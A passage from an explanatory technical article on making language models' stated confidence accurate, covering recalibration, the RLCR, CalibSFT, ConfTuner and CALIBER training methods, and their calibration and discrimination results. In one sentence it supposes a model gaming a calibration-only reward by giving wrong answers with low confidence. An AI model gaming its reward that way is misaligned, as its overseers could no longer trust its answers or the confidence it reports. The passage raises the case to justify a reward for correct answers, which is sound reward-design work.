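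The merger reduces resolution, but it raises the AUROC on the data used for fitting from 0.65 to 0.71, because those two groups were in the wrong order. If they were in the wrong order only by chance, the merger lowers the AUROC on new answers. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 70% for answers given with 85% confidence, 90% for those given with 90% and 95% for those given with 95%. On new answers, the AUROC would then be 0.698 with the original numbers and 0.684 with the merged ones. The loss is small here, but it grows when a small data set leads to many mergers.

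### Good calibration, weak discrimination

Kumaran and colleagues, whose study of abstention was discussed earlier, also recalibrated their four models' stated confidence. They fitted an isotonic curve on 1,000 four-option questions and tested it on another 1,000 from the same source. For token probabilities, they used *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores for the four options by a constant before converting them into probabilities.

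| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, stated and recalibrated | ECE, token probabilities after scaling | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

The team's text gives the range of ECE after recalibration as 0.005 to 0.032, which leaves out GPT-4o's 0.001. The 0.001 is partly luck, because even if the recalibration curve had assigned a single value to every answer, the accuracy on two sets of 1,000 questions would typically differ by about 0.017.

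After recalibration, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in all four models, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in all four. (The calibration comparison somewhat favours stated confidence, because an isotonic curve is more flexible than a single constant.)

With an AUROC of 0.546, GPT-4o's confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and recalibration can't do much about that. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. If its recalibrated confidence took two values, each for half of the answers, those values would be about 68% and 59% at that AUROC. The Brier score would be 0.229, compared with 0.231 for stating 63.7% every time.

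Kumaran's team reports a single AUROC for stated confidence, reasoning that recalibration preserves the order of the confidence values. Isotonic regression can merge some of those values, so the AUROC may change slightly after recalibration, but no isotonic curve could close the gap between the AUROC of stated confidence and that of token probabilities.

### When the questions change

A recalibration curve describes a model's record on one set of questions. Suppose Model B moves on to easier questions and gets 90% of them right. As before, it states 95% for three quarters of its right answers and one eighth of its wrong ones, and 85% for the rest. Its accuracy is now 98% at the higher number and 72% at the lower one:

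| Stated | Recalibrated on the old questions | Accuracy on the new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 98% |
| 85% | 30% | 72% |

The old correction makes calibration worse on the new questions, raising the ECE from 0.06 to 0.19. It also raises the Brier score from 0.081 to 0.135, which is worse than the 0.09 from stating 90% confidence on every question. The correction leaves the AUROC unchanged at 0.8125.

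If only the base rate has changed, multiplying the odds of each recalibrated number by a single factor corrects it. Here the odds of a right answer have risen from 60:40 to 90:10, so the factor is six, which turns 90% into 98% and 30% into 72%. But this requires an estimate of accuracy on the new questions, and it fails if the model also uses its numbers differently there, for example by stating 95% for most of its wrong answers on an unfamiliar subject. Fitting a new curve on questions of the new type is safer.

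### Dawid's objection to recalibration

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid argued that a coherent forecaster who has seen all past outcomes can't recalibrate. Suppose that only half of the events to which this forecaster gave 70% have happened. If the forecaster still arrives at 70% for the next event, that probability already reflects this record. Replacing it with 50% to match the record would mean having two probabilities for one event on the same information.

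The argument doesn't apply to someone else who uses the forecaster's numbers. For that person, the stated number is evidence, like the reading of a thermometer known to run five degrees too high. A user can believe without contradiction that an answer has a 30% chance of being right when Model B states 85% confidence in it.

### A reward for honest confidence

Training changes the model itself, using feedback on its answers. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each question, a program gives each reply a reward, and an update makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states, so it doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately.

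RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a method by Mehul Damani and colleagues, subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

reward = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence.

| | 10% stated | 50% stated | 90% stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Wrong answer | −0.01 | −0.25 | −0.81 |

If an answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is

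q − q(1 − q) − (c − q)² = q² − (c − q)².

The last term is zero when the model states its true chance of being correct, and q² grows with that chance, so the best strategy is to answer as well as possible and then report confidence honestly. The separate reward for correctness is necessary because, as Finlay and colleagues point out, a model trained only on the calibration reward could score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

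The reward also favours discrimination. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 30% chance. Stating those chances earns 0.45 on average, while stating 60% every time earns 0.36. The difference of 0.09 is the resolution. So if training with this reward doesn't improve discrimination, the cause must be how the model learns.

### What happened to Qwen3-8B

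The Qwen3-8B result mentioned earlier, which Wang and colleagues reported in September 2026, is such a failure. They trained the model on about 37,000 mathematics questions in separate runs with RLCR and two other methods that reward calibration. Across the three methods, ECE fell during training from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14, while AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

However, in the same team's tests of the finished models, discrimination was better after RLCR than in the original model. Average AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.824 on eight sets of mathematics questions and from 0.657 to 0.694 on eight sets of other questions. The gain was large on the 2026 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, where AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.94, but small on the university-level problems of MinervaMath, where it rose from 0.608 to 0.616.

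The conflict may arise because training kept only questions that the model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Confidence that mainly tracks question difficulty would look less useful on these questions than in a test that also includes very easy and very hard ones. The safest reading is that RLCR improves discrimination, but less than its reward would allow.

### Why rare numbers stay rare

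Wang's team traces the weakness to saturation, because the model learns only from numbers that it tries.

The argument treats the choice of a number as a choice from a list. The model has a score for each number, which determines the probability πᵢ of writing it. Let uᵢ be the average reward for writing number i, and let J be the average reward over all the numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The slope of J with respect to the score of number i, which sets the size of the update, is

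πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

When a number's probability is close to zero, its score barely changes, even if that number would receive a much higher reward than the others.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" with probability 0.99 and "30%" with probability 0.01. The expected squared error is 0.6325 for "95%" and 0.21 for "30%", so "30%" is far better, but the slope for its score is only 0.004. If the model wrote each number half of the time, the slope would be 0.106, about 25 times as steep. With eight replies to a question, as in this training, there is also a 92% chance (0.99⁸) that "30%" never appears.

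A model can become better calibrated by shifting from one common number to another, say from 95% to 85%, which reduces its average overconfidence but does not separate right answers from wrong ones. After RLCR, the three most common confidence numbers still appeared in 68% of Qwen's replies on mathematics. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

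The formula is correct for a separate list of scores, but a real model uses the same parameters for every question. Learning to state low confidence on one question can therefore make the model more likely to do so on others. The proof shows how this problem could arise, but not how much of the weakness the problem explains.

### CalibSFT

The team's remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning starts. It works by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies:

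1. The original model answers each training question 50 times, and a program marks the answers.
2. Each reply gets a confidence target halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and the reply's own result, 1 or 0.
3. The target replaces the number that the model wrote.
4. The team draws an equal number of replies for each target, 349 for each of 100 values.
5. The model learns to write the targets in all replies, but it imitates the reasoning and answers only of the right ones.

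If the model solves a question in 20 of 50 attempts, its correct answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. The average target is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%, the same as the success rate. The targets therefore reflect both the difficulty of the question and whether the particular answer is correct. In a smaller experiment, these targets gave an AUROC of 0.797 on mathematics, compared with 0.733 for the success rate alone and 0.681 for the correctness of the answer alone.

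The table compares the original Qwen3-8B with four trained versions.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

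CalibSFT followed by RLCR was best on every measure. Its advantage over RLCR alone held when the team repeated the training with three random seeds. Running CalibSFT before each of four other reinforcement learning methods also improved the average AUROC and ECE.

On the other questions, CalibSFT by itself improved calibration but worsened discrimination, roughly halving the ECE while lowering the AUROC. It also made the model badly underconfident on easy problems. On school arithmetic, where the model got about 94% right, the ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306. The likely cause is step 4, which makes low targets as common as high ones in the training data. RLCR then corrected the underconfidence, bringing the ECE on arithmetic down to 0.028.

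These results fit the explanation about rare numbers but don't prove it. CalibSFT also gives the model a lot of extra information about which of its answers were right, and the higher AUROC on mathematics after CalibSFT alone shows that the model benefits from this information before any reinforcement learning. A wider spread of numbers also doesn't guarantee better discrimination. When the team skipped the balancing in step 4, the fine-tuned model put 76% of its replies at the two extremes, but its AUROC was slightly higher than with balancing (0.817 against 0.799).

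### ConfTuner

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid sampling the number altogether. The model answers a question, a program marks the answer, and the training software reads the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100. The model then learns to reduce

loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is the squared error that the model would have on average if it wrote its confidence many times. The team proved that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance of being right.

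Every possible number contributes to each update, so the update doesn't depend on which number is sampled. But the slope for each number's score still contains the factor qᵢ, as in the formula from Wang's team, so the score of a number with almost no probability changes slowly at first.

Training used only one answer to each of 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining several facts, and took four minutes on four graphics processors. The table gives the results on HotpotQA and the average over four other sets, which cover arithmetic, trivia, implicit reasoning and common misconceptions.

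| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.688 | 0.738 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Four other sets | 0.226 | 0.125 | 0.568 | 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.686 | 0.718 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Four other sets | 0.315 | 0.254 | 0.598 | 0.678 |
| Ministral 8B | HotpotQA | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.520 | 0.791 |
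| Ministral 8B | Four other sets | 0.380 | 0.210 | 0.522 | 0.654 |

Both properties improved for all three models, and the gains in AUROC carried over to the other sets. Some failures don't show in the averages. On the set that tests implicit reasoning, Ministral's ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.182, but its AUROC stayed at 0.51. Qwen remained very overconfident even on the type of question it had trained on.

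Li's team also trained Llama to rate answers from GPT-4o, which outsiders can't train in the same way. Averaged over the five sets, Llama's ratings had an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. About three quarters of the gain in AUROC came from the implicit reasoning questions.

### CALIBER

Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, trains a model to state its confidence before it reasons and again after it answers. The reward for each statement uses squared error, comparing the first with the share of right answers among several replies to the question and the second with whether that particular answer was right. The model also earns rewards for a right answer and for keeping to the required format.

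The team had a similar problem with rare numbers. When it applied all the rewards from the start, the model's first estimate collapsed to a few values and never recovered. All replies to a question share the same target for that estimate, so if the model writes similar numbers each time, the rewards barely differ and the model learns little. The team therefore trained only the first estimate for the first 400 of 500 steps in a model with 7 billion parameters, and for the first 100 of 500 in one with 30 billion.

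The table gives results for the estimate made after answering, on 1,000 mathematics problems like those used in training. CoCA-lite is the team's simplified version of a method that trains only an estimate made before answering.

| Training | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
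| CoCA-lite | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER was clearly better than RLCR in the smaller model. In the larger one, the two were about equal, since their ECEs differed by 0.007, which could easily be due to chance with 1,000 questions. The team also used these questions to choose which version of each model to keep, so all the scores may be slightly too good. RLCR again improved discrimination considerably, which is further evidence against treating the Qwen training curves as a general rule.

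The larger CoCA-lite model is a real counterpart of Model A. Its accuracy was 82.8% and its Brier score was 0.143, almost the same as the 0.142 it would have scored by stating 82.8% confidence on every question. Training had taught it to state something close to its average accuracy each time, so it had one of the best calibration scores in the test, but its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

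### Testing whether the gains carry over

A fair test of training needs a comparison with recalibration, because lower calibration error on familiar questions is something a simple curve can achieve without changing the model. The main comparisons for ConfTuner, CALIBER and CalibSFT don't include the original model with recalibrated numbers. A test could include it as follows:

1. Fit a recalibration curve to the original model's numbers on the training task.
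2. Give the original model with this curve, and the trained model without one, a new task that neither the curve nor the training has covered.
3. Compare their ECE, AUROC and Brier scores, and include the Brier score of the base rate.
4. Recalibrate both models on half of the new questions and compare their Brier scores on the other half.

Step 3 shows which models' stated confidence a user could trust on a new task without further work. Step 4 removes most of the difference in calibration between models, so the remaining differences come mainly from discrimination and accuracy.

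Published results answer part of step 3. Finlay's team tested CALIBER on graduate-level science (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA) after training on mathematics. The last column shows the score for always stating the trained model's accuracy on that set as the confidence.

| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Brier score after | Brier score of the base rate |
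|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GPQA | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| 7B | SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| 30B | GPQA | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| 30B | TriviaQA | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| 30B | SimpleQA | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

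Calibration improved in all six rows and discrimination in five. The exception was the smaller model on GPQA, where the ECE fell by more than three quarters but the AUROC didn't change. Its Brier score there was slightly worse than that of the base rate, so stating the model's average accuracy for every question, estimated from a few hundred marked answers, could have worked as well. The larger model's AUROC on trivia rose from 0.597 to 0.857, far more than an ordinary recalibration curve could achieve.

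Matching each estimate to its own target seems to help mainly with calibration. With the two targets swapped, the ECE was higher on all three new tasks in both models, by 0.03 to 0.23, while the AUROC was sometimes better and sometimes worse. For the larger model, the swapped version also had a longer first training stage (400 steps instead of 100), which may explain part of the difference.

SimpleQA is the hardest test, because the models got only about 5% of the questions right. Training more than halved the ECE, but the models' stated confidence was still far too high, and both had much worse Brier scores than they would have had by always stating the base rate. A user who moves a trained model to a task this different from its training tasks still needs to recalibrate it on the new task. Even 300 marked answers, about 15 of them right, would be enough to show that most of the stated confidences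 should be much lower.
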